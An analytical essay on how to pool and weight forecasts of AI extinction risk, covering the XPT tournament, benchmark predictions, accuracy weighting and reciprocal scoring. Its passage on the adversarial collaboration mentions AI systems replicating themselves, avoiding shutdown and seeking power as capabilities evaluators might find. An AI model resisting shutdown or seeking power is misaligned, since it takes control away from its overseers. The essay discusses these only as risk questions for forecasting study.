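This is negative, meaning that the forecaster beats the trend, only if the average of a × e is more than half the average of a². If a forecaster predicts ten units away from the trend, the outcome has to land, on average, more than five units away in the same direction. A forecaster who gets the direction right but predicts more than twice the actual departure from the trend does worse than someone who just extended the trend. The medians for carbon capture, 32 and 60 times the outcome, suggest that many participants expected a surge in the industry that hadn't come by 2024.

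Losing to these rules is therefore less embarrassing than it sounds, but it is a reason for caution about weighting extinction forecasts by early accuracy. The no-change rule beat or matched most participants, and it gives human extinction a probability of zero. Including it in the log-odds pool because of its accuracy would bring the pooled forecast to zero. That result would be unreasonable, because the rule did well only because the years were quiet, and its accuracy is not evidence about AI. Some participants may also have scored well by habitually expecting little to happen, and the scores alone can't distinguish them from participants who understood the questions.

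### Accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100

FRI found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and participants' estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If participants had scored well because they habitually expected little to happen, the more accurate ones should have given lower estimates of long-term risk.

FRI also split participants into four equal groups by accuracy and plotted each group's median estimate of risk by 2100 with a 95% bootstrap interval. It concluded that accuracy "did not consistently align with any particular position on long-term risks."

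A comparison of quartiles is easy to understand but not very sensitive. With 169 participants, each quartile has about 42 people. If their log-odds for AI extinction have a standard deviation of 3, as assumed in the earlier examples, the 95% interval for a quartile's median extends about threefold in each direction. For a median of 1%, the interval would be roughly 0.3% to 3%, which covers nearly the whole gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. The medians of the most and least accurate quartiles could differ by a factor of almost five without being significantly different statistically. So overlapping intervals in such a plot don't show that accurate and inaccurate people agree.

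The correlation is the better guide to what weighting would do because it uses everyone's exact score. If the weights rise linearly with accuracy, and accuracy is uncorrelated with the log-odds of the forecasts, then by the covariance result the reference pool stays at 1.07%, however unequal the weights.

### What a correlation near zero can rule out

A sample of 169 people can't show that a correlation is exactly zero. The usual method for calculating the uncertainty, Fisher's transformation, converts the correlation to a value with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people. For 169 people, the standard error is 0.078, so the 95% interval around an observed correlation of zero is about ±0.15.

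The next table converts these intervals into pooled probabilities, assuming an observed correlation of zero in each row, a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds, and weights with a coefficient of variation of 0.5. The ranges are calculated from these assumptions and are not FRI's results.

| People whose forecasts receive weights | Number | 95% interval for the correlation | Estimate before weighting | Range the interval allows |
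|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 169 | ±0.15 | 1.07% | 0.86% to 1.34% |
| Superforecasters who answered | 88 | ±0.21 | 0.38% | 0.28% to 0.52% |
| AI experts who answered | 29 | ±0.37 | 3% | 1.8% to 5.1% |

For the tournament as a whole, the null result rules out any correlation strong enough for weights this mild to bring the pool near either group's median. It rules out much less for the AI experts, because 29 people are too few to show whether the more accurate ones are considerably more or less worried than their colleagues.

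The range in the table is for the correlation in a much larger population of similar forecasters. Sampling error doesn't affect what happens to the XPT's own average when accurate participants count for more, because the covariance result is algebra and uses the observed correlation among the 169 people who took part. It does affect any conclusion about whether accurate forecasters in general worry more or less about AI, which is the reason to care about the weights.

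It also helps to ask how often a study of this size would notice a link that really existed.

| True correlation between the scores and the forecasts | Chance that 169 people give a significant result |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25% |
| 0.15 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 74% |
| 0.30 | 98% |

FRI would almost certainly have detected a moderate link but could easily have missed a weak one. Testing several risks gave it more chances to find a link, but this helps less than it seems to, because participants who gave higher estimates for one risk tended to give higher estimates for the others.

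The true uncertainty is larger because Fisher's formula, like an ordinary bootstrap, ignores the dependence between teammates. If teams had twelve members, and any two teammates had a correlation of 0.3 in their scores and also in their AI forecasts, the variance of the correlation between scores and forecasts would roughly double (1 + 11 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 2). The interval for all participants would then widen from ±0.15 to ±0.21. If teammates were correlated only in their scores or only in their forecasts, the interval would not change.

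### An unreliable score hides part of the link

Luck in the accuracy scores dilutes their correlation with the forecasts. With λ again standing for the reliability of the score,

> observed correlation = √λ × correlation with true skill

Dividing the observed correlation by √λ, the standard correction for attenuation, undoes the dilution. If the observed correlation is zero, the corrected one is also zero, but the interval around it is wider.

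| Reliability of the accuracy score | 95% interval for the correlation with true skill | Reference pool if one could weight by true skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no luck) | ±0.15 | 0.86% to 1.34% |
| 0.8 | ±0.17 | 0.84% to 1.38% |
| 0.5 | ±0.21 | 0.78% to 1.47% |
| 0.3 | ±0.27 | 0.72% to 1.61% |
| 0.2 | ±0.34 | 0.65% to 1.76% |

The last column uses the same assumptions about spread and weights as before. Even if luck accounted for four-fifths of the variation in scores, gentle weights based on true skill would keep the pooled forecast between the two group medians.

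More severe weights, however, could still move the pool substantially. With a reliability of 0.5, keeping only the quarter of participants with the most true skill could put the pool between 0.48% and 2.4%. With a reliability of 0.2, the range would be 0.30% to 3.8%, which extends past both medians. The null result therefore can't rule out that the very best forecasters, if anyone could identify them, would side firmly with one camp.

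Which row is realistic depends on how consistently people do well from one question to the next. If r₁ is the average correlation between a person's standardized scores on any two questions, a score based on k questions has a reliability of

> λ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

If r₁ is 0.03, the score of someone who answered all 38 resolved questions would have a reliability of 0.54, and the score of someone who answered 20 would have a reliability of 0.38. If r₁ is 0.01, these figures fall to 0.28 and 0.17. Such low correlations are plausible because a single yes-or-no outcome is mostly luck and the questions cover topics as unrelated as bioweapons and hydrogen prices. A reliability of about 0.5 is a reasonable working figure for the XPT, though perhaps generous, since many participants answered only some of the questions.

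A deeper reason to doubt r₁ is that accuracy may not be one skill. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of several geopolitical tournaments, starts from the question of whether good forecasters know the subject, reason well about probability, do both, or have a separate talent. To the extent that accuracy depends on knowledge of the subject, a score averaged over several fields will have low reliability as a measure of general skill, and adding questions from more fields will do little to raise it.

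Better scoring could recover some of the lost signal. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, a set of slides on 1,194 forecasters, applies item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of test questions and the ability of candidates together. The resulting ability estimates were less uncertain than conventional accuracy scores for the same people. Such a model could extract more information from the XPT's 38 questions because it gives more weight to questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones. With only 169 people and many gaps in their answers, though, it would be hard to identify those questions.

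Noise in the extinction forecasts also weakens the observed correlation. Someone who wrote 1% one week might have written 2% the next. If the forecasts had a reliability of 0.8 and the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.5, the interval for the correlation between true skill and settled opinion would be ±0.24.

### A pool that stays put and a skill that matters

The correction for attenuation estimates how forecasts relate to forecasters' underlying skill. It can't improve the pooled forecast, because analysts can weight participants only by their noisy accuracy scores, and doing so hardly changes the result. More skilled forecasters may still give somewhat higher or lower forecasts of AI extinction risk.

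FRI's null result is some evidence against the view that skilled forecasters are markedly less, or markedly more, worried about AI extinction. If forecasting skill made people doubt AI extinction, with a true correlation of −0.3, a study of 169 people would detect the diluted correlation about 79% of the time at a reliability of 0.5. If the true correlation were only −0.2, the chance of detecting it would fall to 45%, and the null result would hardly count as evidence against it.

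Skill could also affect the spread of forecasts without changing their average. Imagine that the most accurate participants all gave forecasts between 0.5% and 2%, while the least accurate ranged from one in a million to 30%, with the same average in log-odds. The correlation would be zero and reweighting wouldn't change the pooled forecast, but the agreement among the accurate participants would be a good reason to trust the middle of the range. An analyst could check this by comparing the spread of forecasts in each accuracy quartile as well as the median. If accurate forecasters were just as scattered as everyone else, that would suggest that whatever helps people predict benchmarks and hydrogen prices doesn't help them resolve their disagreement about AI.

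FRI concludes that short-term accuracy so far gives limited evidence about whose long-term assessments are most credible. That seems right. The scores did not show either of the two groups to be poor forecasters.

### Opposite mistakes on AI and climate

An average over all 38 questions can also be near zero because it combines two opposite tendencies. A participant who expects all technology to advance quickly does well on the AI questions, where progress outran most forecasts, but makes large errors on hydrogen and carbon capture. The opposite is true of someone who expects slow change. If participants who expect fast progress also fear AI extinction more, then that fear goes with good scores on the AI questions and bad scores on the hydrogen and carbon capture questions.

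Opposite correlations on the AI questions and the other questions can cancel out in the overall score. Suppose that a third of the questions concern AI, that scores on them are uncorrelated with scores on the rest, and that luck matters equally on every question. If worry about AI correlated at 0.28 with the average score on the AI questions and at −0.20 with the average score on the others, its correlation with the overall score would be about zero. An analyst who saw only the overall score would conclude that accuracy and worry were unrelated.

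FRI's medians fit this pattern, with the experts expecting faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. But the medians don't prove it, because the domain experts on hydrogen were climate specialists and those on benchmarks were AI specialists, so two different groups could each have been optimistic about their own field. An analyst has to score the AI questions separately to find out whether the same individuals did well on one topic and badly on the other.

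## Weighting by accuracy on the AI questions alone

Skill at predicting hydrogen prices may have little to do with judgment about AI, so an analyst might score participants on the AI questions only. The experts did better than the superforecasters on those questions. How much this should change the pooled forecast depends mainly on how many separate pieces of evidence the AI questions provide.

### Forecasts of three benchmarks and the Olympiad

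The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that the AI experts and the superforecasters assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for comparing AI systems. It also gives both groups' probabilities that AI would reach gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

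| Test | What it involves | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Hard problems that require full written proofs | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
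| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Neither group did well. Both gave each result less than a 50% chance, though the experts were closer. If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82 (lower is better). A forecast of 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

### From four ratios to a weight

The last column gives likelihood ratios. If one group gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 10%, and the event happens, the evidence favors the first group by two to one. An analyst who initially trusts both groups equally can use that ratio as the relative weight on the two groups' forecasts. The pooled figures that follow are calculated from FRI's percentages, and FRI has not published them.

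If the four outcomes are independent, their ratios multiply to about 65. This gives the experts 98.5% of the weight and raises the log-odds pool from the reference value of 1.07% to about 2.9%, almost the experts' median. If the four outcomes count as a single piece of evidence, the geometric mean of the ratios, about 2.8, is a natural choice. This gives the experts 74% of the weight and raises the pool to about 1.8%.

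The four outcomes are unlikely to be independent. The same large language models take all three benchmark tests, so one better model can raise every score, and MATH and the Olympiad both involve competition mathematics. Anyone who had learned in 2022 that AI would do far better than expected on MATH should have raised their forecasts for the other three. Independence would imply that the experts gave the four outcomes together a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000.

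At the opposite extreme, Olympiad gold might never occur without the three benchmark results. The probability of all four outcomes would then equal that of the gold medal alone, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. That gives a ratio of 3.7 and a pooled forecast of 1.95%, close to the result with the geometric mean.

The truth is probably between these extremes. The next table shows the geometric mean raised to the power of the number of independent pieces of evidence.

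| Independent pieces of evidence | Experts' weight relative to superforecasters' | Experts' share of the weight | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.07% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 74% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 89% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 65 | 98.5% | 2.9% |

By a common approximation, four questions whose errors have a correlation of one-third contain as much information as two independent questions. Four outcomes are too few to estimate that correlation well, so the analyst has to choose it, and the choice largely determines whether the pooled forecast is a compromise or just the experts' forecast.

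The result also depends on the weighting formula and the averaging method. Weights inversely proportional to the Brier scores, 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, would give the experts only 1.4 times the superforecasters' weight, and the pooled forecast would be 1.28%. Someone who reads the likelihood ratios as evidence about which group is right should average the probabilities instead of the log-odds. The mean would then rise from 1.69% with equal weights to 2.3% if the evidence is counted once, or 3.0% if it is counted four times.

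The reference pool also gives each expert more weight than each superforecaster before any scoring, because it weights the two groups equally. Starting instead from the headcount pool of 0.64% and multiplying each expert's weight by 2.8 gives 1.04%, almost exactly the reference value. Anyone who chose equal group weights because AI experts should know more about AI would partly double-count that advantage by adding the benchmark evidence.

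### Relevance and a shared error about speed

The main reason to use this weighting is that the AI questions are more relevant to AI extinction risk than the others are. Someone who badly misjudges how fast AI improves may also misjudge when it will become dangerous, while a mistake about carbon capture doesn't suggest this. If the superforecasters gave low extinction forecasts partly because they expected slow AI progress, the benchmark results show a flaw in their reasoning.

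*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) provides some outside evidence of a difference between the groups. It describes a forecasting experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still forecast too low. This suggests that the XPT result was not due to chance in who was recruited. It does not independently confirm that result, though, because both projects asked about MATH over overlapping years, and the same jump in performance surprised both sets of forecasters.

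If the problem is a shared error about speed, however, giving the experts more weight is an odd way to fix it, because they underestimated progress too and their extinction forecasts may also need correcting. A more direct method is to ask everyone to forecast on the assumption that AI advances quickly. FRI's later survey did something close to this by asking participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. Under that assumption, an equal-weight log-odds pool of the two groups' medians rises from 0.67% to 2.5%.

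That is a larger proportional change than any in the table above, and it requires no judgment about which forecasters are more skilled. It overstates the correction, since good benchmark scores by 2025 don't guarantee general intelligence by 2070. But it shows that news about AI can raise the pooled forecast because of what it implies about AI, even if the weights don't change. An analyst who applied both methods in full would again count some of the evidence twice.

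### The experts were further off on climate technology

The experts' advantage seems less likely to reflect general insight given the climate questions, on which the domain experts' median was less accurate than the superforecasters'. The domain experts' median was off by a factor of 2.1 on the price of green hydrogen, compared with 1.7 for the superforecasters, and by a factor of 60 on carbon capture, compared with 32.

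Comparing these errors with the AI ratios requires an assumption about how uncertain the forecasters were. Suppose both groups' forecasts followed a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.5 for the hydrogen price and a factor of 5 for carbon capture. The outcomes would then favor the superforecasters by 2.6 to 1 on hydrogen and 2.5 to 1 on carbon capture. Each ratio is about as strong as a typical AI result favoring the experts. Wider distributions would give weaker ratios.

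The comparison weakens the general argument that specialists are better at judging the pace of their own field, though a climate specialist's error about the price of hydrogen is no reason to trust an AI expert less. Specialists may simply tend to be optimistic about their own subject, and AI experts with that tendency would have scored well on the AI questions whether or not they understood AI better.

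The scores can't separate these explanations because progress was faster than expected on every AI result in the table. A participant who predicted rapid progress on everything would have beaten a careful forecaster who gave moderate probabilities. To distinguish knowledge from optimism, an analyst needs AI questions on which most forecasters expected fast progress and it did not happen. The 38 resolved questions include indicators of AI progress besides these four tests, and a score for the AI questions should count them too, because choosing only the most striking surprises would exaggerate the experts' advantage.

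### A difference between groups is not a score for individuals

FRI's benchmark probabilities describe two groups. Suppose the AI experts were more accurate as a group, but within each group the accurate and inaccurate members were equally worried about extinction. Weighting individuals by their AI scores would then raise the pooled forecast only because experts would get more weight on average. The score would be a noisy indicator of who is an expert, which the analyst already knows.

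The pattern within the groups could even be the opposite of the pattern between them. The AI experts might be more accurate and more worried than the superforecasters, while the most accurate AI experts are the least worried in their group. An analyst would need each person's scores and extinction forecasts to check this, and with only 29 AI experts the answer would be imprecise.

Scoring individuals on so few questions could also make their scores look more trustworthy than they are. Participants' scores on the four questions would probably correlate fairly well with one another. If the average correlation between any two were 0.3, the reliability formula would give the four-question score a reliability of 0.63, higher than the 0.54 for all 38 questions with an average correlation of 0.03. But the correlation would come largely from one belief, that language models would improve quickly.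 People who held it would have scored well on all four questions because of the same run of events. The formula measures how consistent people's scores are, not whether the people with high scores would do well again if progress slowed.

### Worried and unworried participants expected similar things

The experts and superforecasters differed on the benchmarks, but the tournament report, as quoted by a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, found "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the forecasters most and least concerned about AI risk. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* likewise describes much more agreement about nearer-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, though with a noticeable spread. AI experts generally expected certain capabilities somewhat earlier and gave higher probabilities to very large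 economic growth.

These findings are compatible because some superforecasters were worried and some experts were not. The comparison by worry matters more for weighting individuals. If worried and unworried people gave similar short-run forecasts, they must have received similar scores, however the questions resolved. The covariance result implies that weights based on those scores would barely move the pooled forecast, even if experts as a group scored clearly better. The rise to 1.8% or 2.9% therefore comes from weighting groups, and weighting individuals could produce a much smaller rise.

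It takes many questions like these to show which camp is more accurate. Suppose that worried forecasters give an event a 45% chance and unworried forecasters give it 40%. The evidence favors the worried by only 1.125 to 1 if the event happens, and the unworried by only 1.09 to 1 if it doesn't. Even if the worried forecasters' probabilities are exactly right, it would take about 450 independent questions of this kind before the evidence typically favored them by ten to one.

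Questions on which the groups' probabilities differ greatly can also be uninformative if both groups expect the likelier answer. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a probability of 1% for the superforecasters and 9% for the domain experts. If he affirms it, the evidence favors the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it favors the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. The four AI tests had some of the same asymmetry. Had all four resolved the other way, the combined evidence for the superforecasters would have been only about 2.2 to 1, even assuming the four were independent.

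One commenter guesses that the more worried forecasters may have a stronger sense that the world is dangerous, perhaps connected with personality. This would explain why they differ so much from the less worried on extinction and so little on benchmarks. The commenter proposes checking this by giving the participants personality tests.

### The search for questions that would separate the camps

FRI tried to find better questions in a project it ran in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how people who strongly disagreed worked together to find out why. The participants were eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned experts. Over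 eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The forecasts were for existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilization as well as extinction. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes did not come from arguments made during the project.

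Their main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of catastrophe the most. Most would resolve by 2030. People can disagree about a near-term question without it being a crux. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a collection of the project's data and code, gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030 at 15%. If the attack happened, Eve would still say 3%. The question therefore has no value of information for her, and her accuracy on it couldn't be used to judge whether her 3% is sensible.

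Even a question that would change someone's forecast may do little to bring forecasters into agreement. For example, a concerned forecaster at 20% might rise to 25% if evaluators found a certain dangerous capability and fall to 15% if they didn't. If she thinks the two results equally likely, she expects her forecast to stay at 20% on average. A skeptic who gives the discovery only a 10% chance expects her to fall to 16% on average. The skeptic expects them to converge only because they disagree about what the evaluators will find, and only one of them can be right about that.

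Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that one of the best cruxes would close about 5% of the gap in expectation, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair of participants, which is less than they had hoped. They also point out that people who disagree this much probably won't find a single question that would settle much, because if one existed, they would already disagree less.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would shift their views. The concerned participants would worry less if AI progressed for years without developing such capabilities. Otherwise, the groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's top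 questions were about alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics' top questions were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power.

Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes. This is a serious problem for weighting by accuracy on MATH or MMLU, since participants said results of that sort would change little. Both groups expected AI to surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about whether AI systems would then develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

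Part of the dispute was still about how long AI would take to reach abilities far beyond those of humans. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Someone who was badly wrong about progress between 2022 and 2025 has some reason to reconsider a date four centuries away. The groups' forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

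The evidence about cruxes comes from 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, who predicted how they would react to events and may have been wrong. A skeptic who dismissed benchmark scores in 2023 might find a long series of underestimates more disturbing in practice. But the project looked specifically for short-run questions that would divide the two camps and found none that would divide them sharply. The four AI tests in the XPT were not chosen for that purpose, so they are unlikely to do much better.

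### Forecasters still underestimate some AI progress

FRI has since begun collecting many more short-run forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces a monthly survey of AI experts (including computer scientists and economists), superforecasters, and members of the public. Its experts are a different and broader group than the XPT's 29, so the results are evidence about how accurate each type of forecaster is, but not about the individuals whose extinction forecasts an analyst would weight.

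In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score any AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030.

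The experts probably underestimated progress, but by less than the percentages suggest, because the test was small. A reader points out that it had 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to their combined total. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the record is the highest score among many models, which favors lucky ones.

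By spring 2026, the panel expected faster progress, but AI still came close to its year-end forecasts by early May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest software task an AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

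The superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than the experts did. Their median date for an AI that could do eight-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. They had also raised their forecasts of AI's wider importance by more. On the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological impact, their average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in about nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

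The panel's forecasts about automated forecasting support the same conclusion, though less clearly. FRI described superforecasters as the group that expected AI to beat top human forecasters soonest, with a median date of 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that this summary differs greatly from FRI's full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter.

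Not all forecasters still underestimate benchmark scores. One who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for 2025 that were somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and far too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. People who have learned from earlier surprises can overcorrect, and a weight that rewards high forecasts would then favor less accurate forecasters. Contests on AI progress may also attract people who are already worried about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 421 entrants in one contest as fairly junior, with short timelines and high estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. When nearly all entrants are worried, a contest can't show much about whether worried people forecast better.

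These later results support the view that underestimating AI was a common mistake in the 2022 XPT, and that superforecasters could correct it. They give less support to the idea that experts have a lasting advantage. Superforecasters now expect faster AI progress but are still less pessimistic than experts about its effects. Forecasting Research Institute figures from the spring 2026 survey show that 69.8% of superforecasters expect AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

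## How reciprocal scoring measures a forecaster

Reciprocal scoring compares a participant's answers with other people's forecasts rather than with outcomes, so it can score people even on questions about 2100. It is harder to establish whether the score shows who is a good forecaster.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. An organizer recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two independent groups. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the median of the other group's forecasts.

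Reciprocal scoring has well-known precedents. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a set of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores their own taste and guesses what the others will guess. Later researchers tried to get honest answers from similar contests. In Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and predict everyone else's, and answers score higher if they turn out to be more common than people predicted. Proxy scoring rules grade a forecast against a stand-in for the outcome, such as an estimate built from other forecasts. Reciprocal scoring is similar to proxy scoring, with the median forecast of a carefully chosen group as the stand-in.

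### Three forecasters and a prize for agreeing

Karger and colleagues explain the main danger with an example. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They don't know one another's strategies, and they win a large prize only if all three give the same number.

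An equilibrium is a set of answers from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The paper lists three equilibria: everyone says 0, everyone says 100 million, or everyone says 500 million. In each case all three forecasters win, and anyone who switched would lose the prize, so the prize gives them no reason to do the modeling. The organizer can't forbid the lazy answers, because she doesn't know that 500 million is the careful one.

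The paper adds three assumptions to get rid of the two bad equilibria:

- Anna always works hard, whatever the others do.
- Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three works hard.
- Everyone believes that people who work hard on the question will reach the same answer.

Bob and Charlie can now win only by saying 500 million, and the paper concludes that this is the only equilibrium left.

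That conclusion is a little too strong. Suppose Anna says 500 million while Bob and Charlie both say 0. Nobody wins, but Bob can't win by switching alone, because Charlie would still be at 0, and the same is true for Charlie. So this is also an equilibrium, and an attractive one if modeling is hard work. Bob has a reason to do that work only if he expects both Anna and Charlie to do it.

The same problem affects the version that Karger and colleagues recommend for practical use, which uses the other group's median. One hardworking member of a team of twelve can't move the median if the other eleven answer 0. Forecasters have to believe that most of the other team is trying, so in practice the method depends mainly on recruiting people whom everyone expects to try.

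### When an honest guess wins

A more general model in the same paper shows why someone who expects effort from others would report an honest estimate. Each forecaster puts in some effort e and obtains an estimate of the unknown quantity θ. The estimate is right on average, with a variance of 1/e, so more effort makes it more precise. The forecaster then submits the forecast f that maximizes

> −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

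Here f̄ is everyone's average forecast, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for matching the others, and C(e) is the cost of the effort. The best forecast is a weighted average of two expectations:

> f = (α × expected truth + π × expected average forecast) / (α + π)

In the model, a forecaster has only her own estimate, and she knows that the others' estimates scatter around the same truth. Her estimate is therefore her best guess of both the truth and their average, and she reports it. A larger prize increases effort without distorting the forecast. If the cost rises in proportion to effort, quadrupling α + π doubles the effort and halves the variance of each forecaster's error.

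This no longer works once forecasters share a starting point. Suppose they have all read the same survey, and an honest forecaster would move a fraction s of the way from the survey's figure to her own estimate. She expects the others to stay close to the survey, so she stays closer to it too. Solving the model with this change, each forecaster moves only this fraction of the way:

> αs / (α + π(1 − s))

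Where an honest forecaster would go halfway, one who cares equally about the truth and the prize goes a third of the way, and one who cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth goes 9% of the way. A larger prize therefore makes forecasters stick closer to what everyone already believed. Karger and colleagues cite a related theoretical result by Waggoner and Chen that paying people for agreement draws out their common knowledge.

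By 2022, forecasters shared many starting points for estimating the risk of AI extinction, including published surveys of researchers. A tournament that asked each person for a single number and paid for agreement would have given them a reason to converge on those starting points.

### An experiment with 1,284 people

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on questions that resolved quickly. In June 2021 they recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants, and asked them to forecast ten quantities for 30 June. Five concerned COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations. The others were the price of oil, the S&P 500 stock index, the temperatures in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes. For each quantity, participants gave a central forecast and four other points describing the range they considered likely.

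The researchers registered their plan in advance. Of the 1,479 people who finished the survey, they excluded 195 who failed checks, rushed, or gave logically impossible answers, which left 1,284. They had randomly assigned these people to three groups, and they added 17 superforecasters as a fourth.

| Group | People | How to win a bonus | Median error, central forecast | Median error, whole range |
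|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Accuracy incentive | 423 | Come close to the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Come close to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Come close to the outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a minority of very bad forecasters raised its average.

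On central forecasts, the reciprocal group did as well as the group that earned bonuses for accuracy (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control group. The two incentives didn't produce significantly different central forecasts on any of the ten questions. But the incentives may not be equally good. With the paper's standard errors of 0.05 for each group, the true difference could be about 0.15, not much less than the 0.18 by which the reciprocal group beat the controls.

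Over the whole range, the group given the accuracy incentive did better (p = 0.03). Karger and colleagues reasonably call the reciprocal group only slightly worse here, but this may be the more relevant comparison for extinction risk, since the ranges cover unlikely outcomes as well as central ones.

The superforecasters' lead over the control group was about three times as large as that of either incentive group. They also worked for a median of 135 minutes, compared with about 40 for the others, so their lead reflects effort as well as talent.

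Members of the public tried to match the superforecasters' forecasts, while the superforecasters tried to match the actual outcomes, so the experiment wasn't reciprocal. The superforecasters had no reason to form a low-effort consensus, so nobody could win by joining one, and the experiment therefore didn't test the bad equilibria from the three-forecaster example.

In the paper's appendix, the median of the group paid for accuracy was closer to the superforecasters' median than the reciprocal group's was on seven of the ten questions, often by a small margin. So paying people to match superforecasters did not bring them closer to superforecasters than paying them to be right. Both groups probably estimated each quantity as well as they could. That supports the theory that the reciprocal incentive produces honest guesses, but we learn little from it about how well anyone can predict other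 people's opinions.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors, Karger and Tetlock, later led the XPT. Independent replication would make its findings more credible.

### Two teams agree about COVID-19

A second study used the fully reciprocal design. In the summer of 2020, two separate teams of a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how 13 policies or policy bundles would change that number. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median.

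The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both could draw on the same published models and news, so some agreement was likely whether or not they were right. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning large gatherings. It gave weaker support to the forecasters' view that the three-week stay-at-home order was the most effective single policy.

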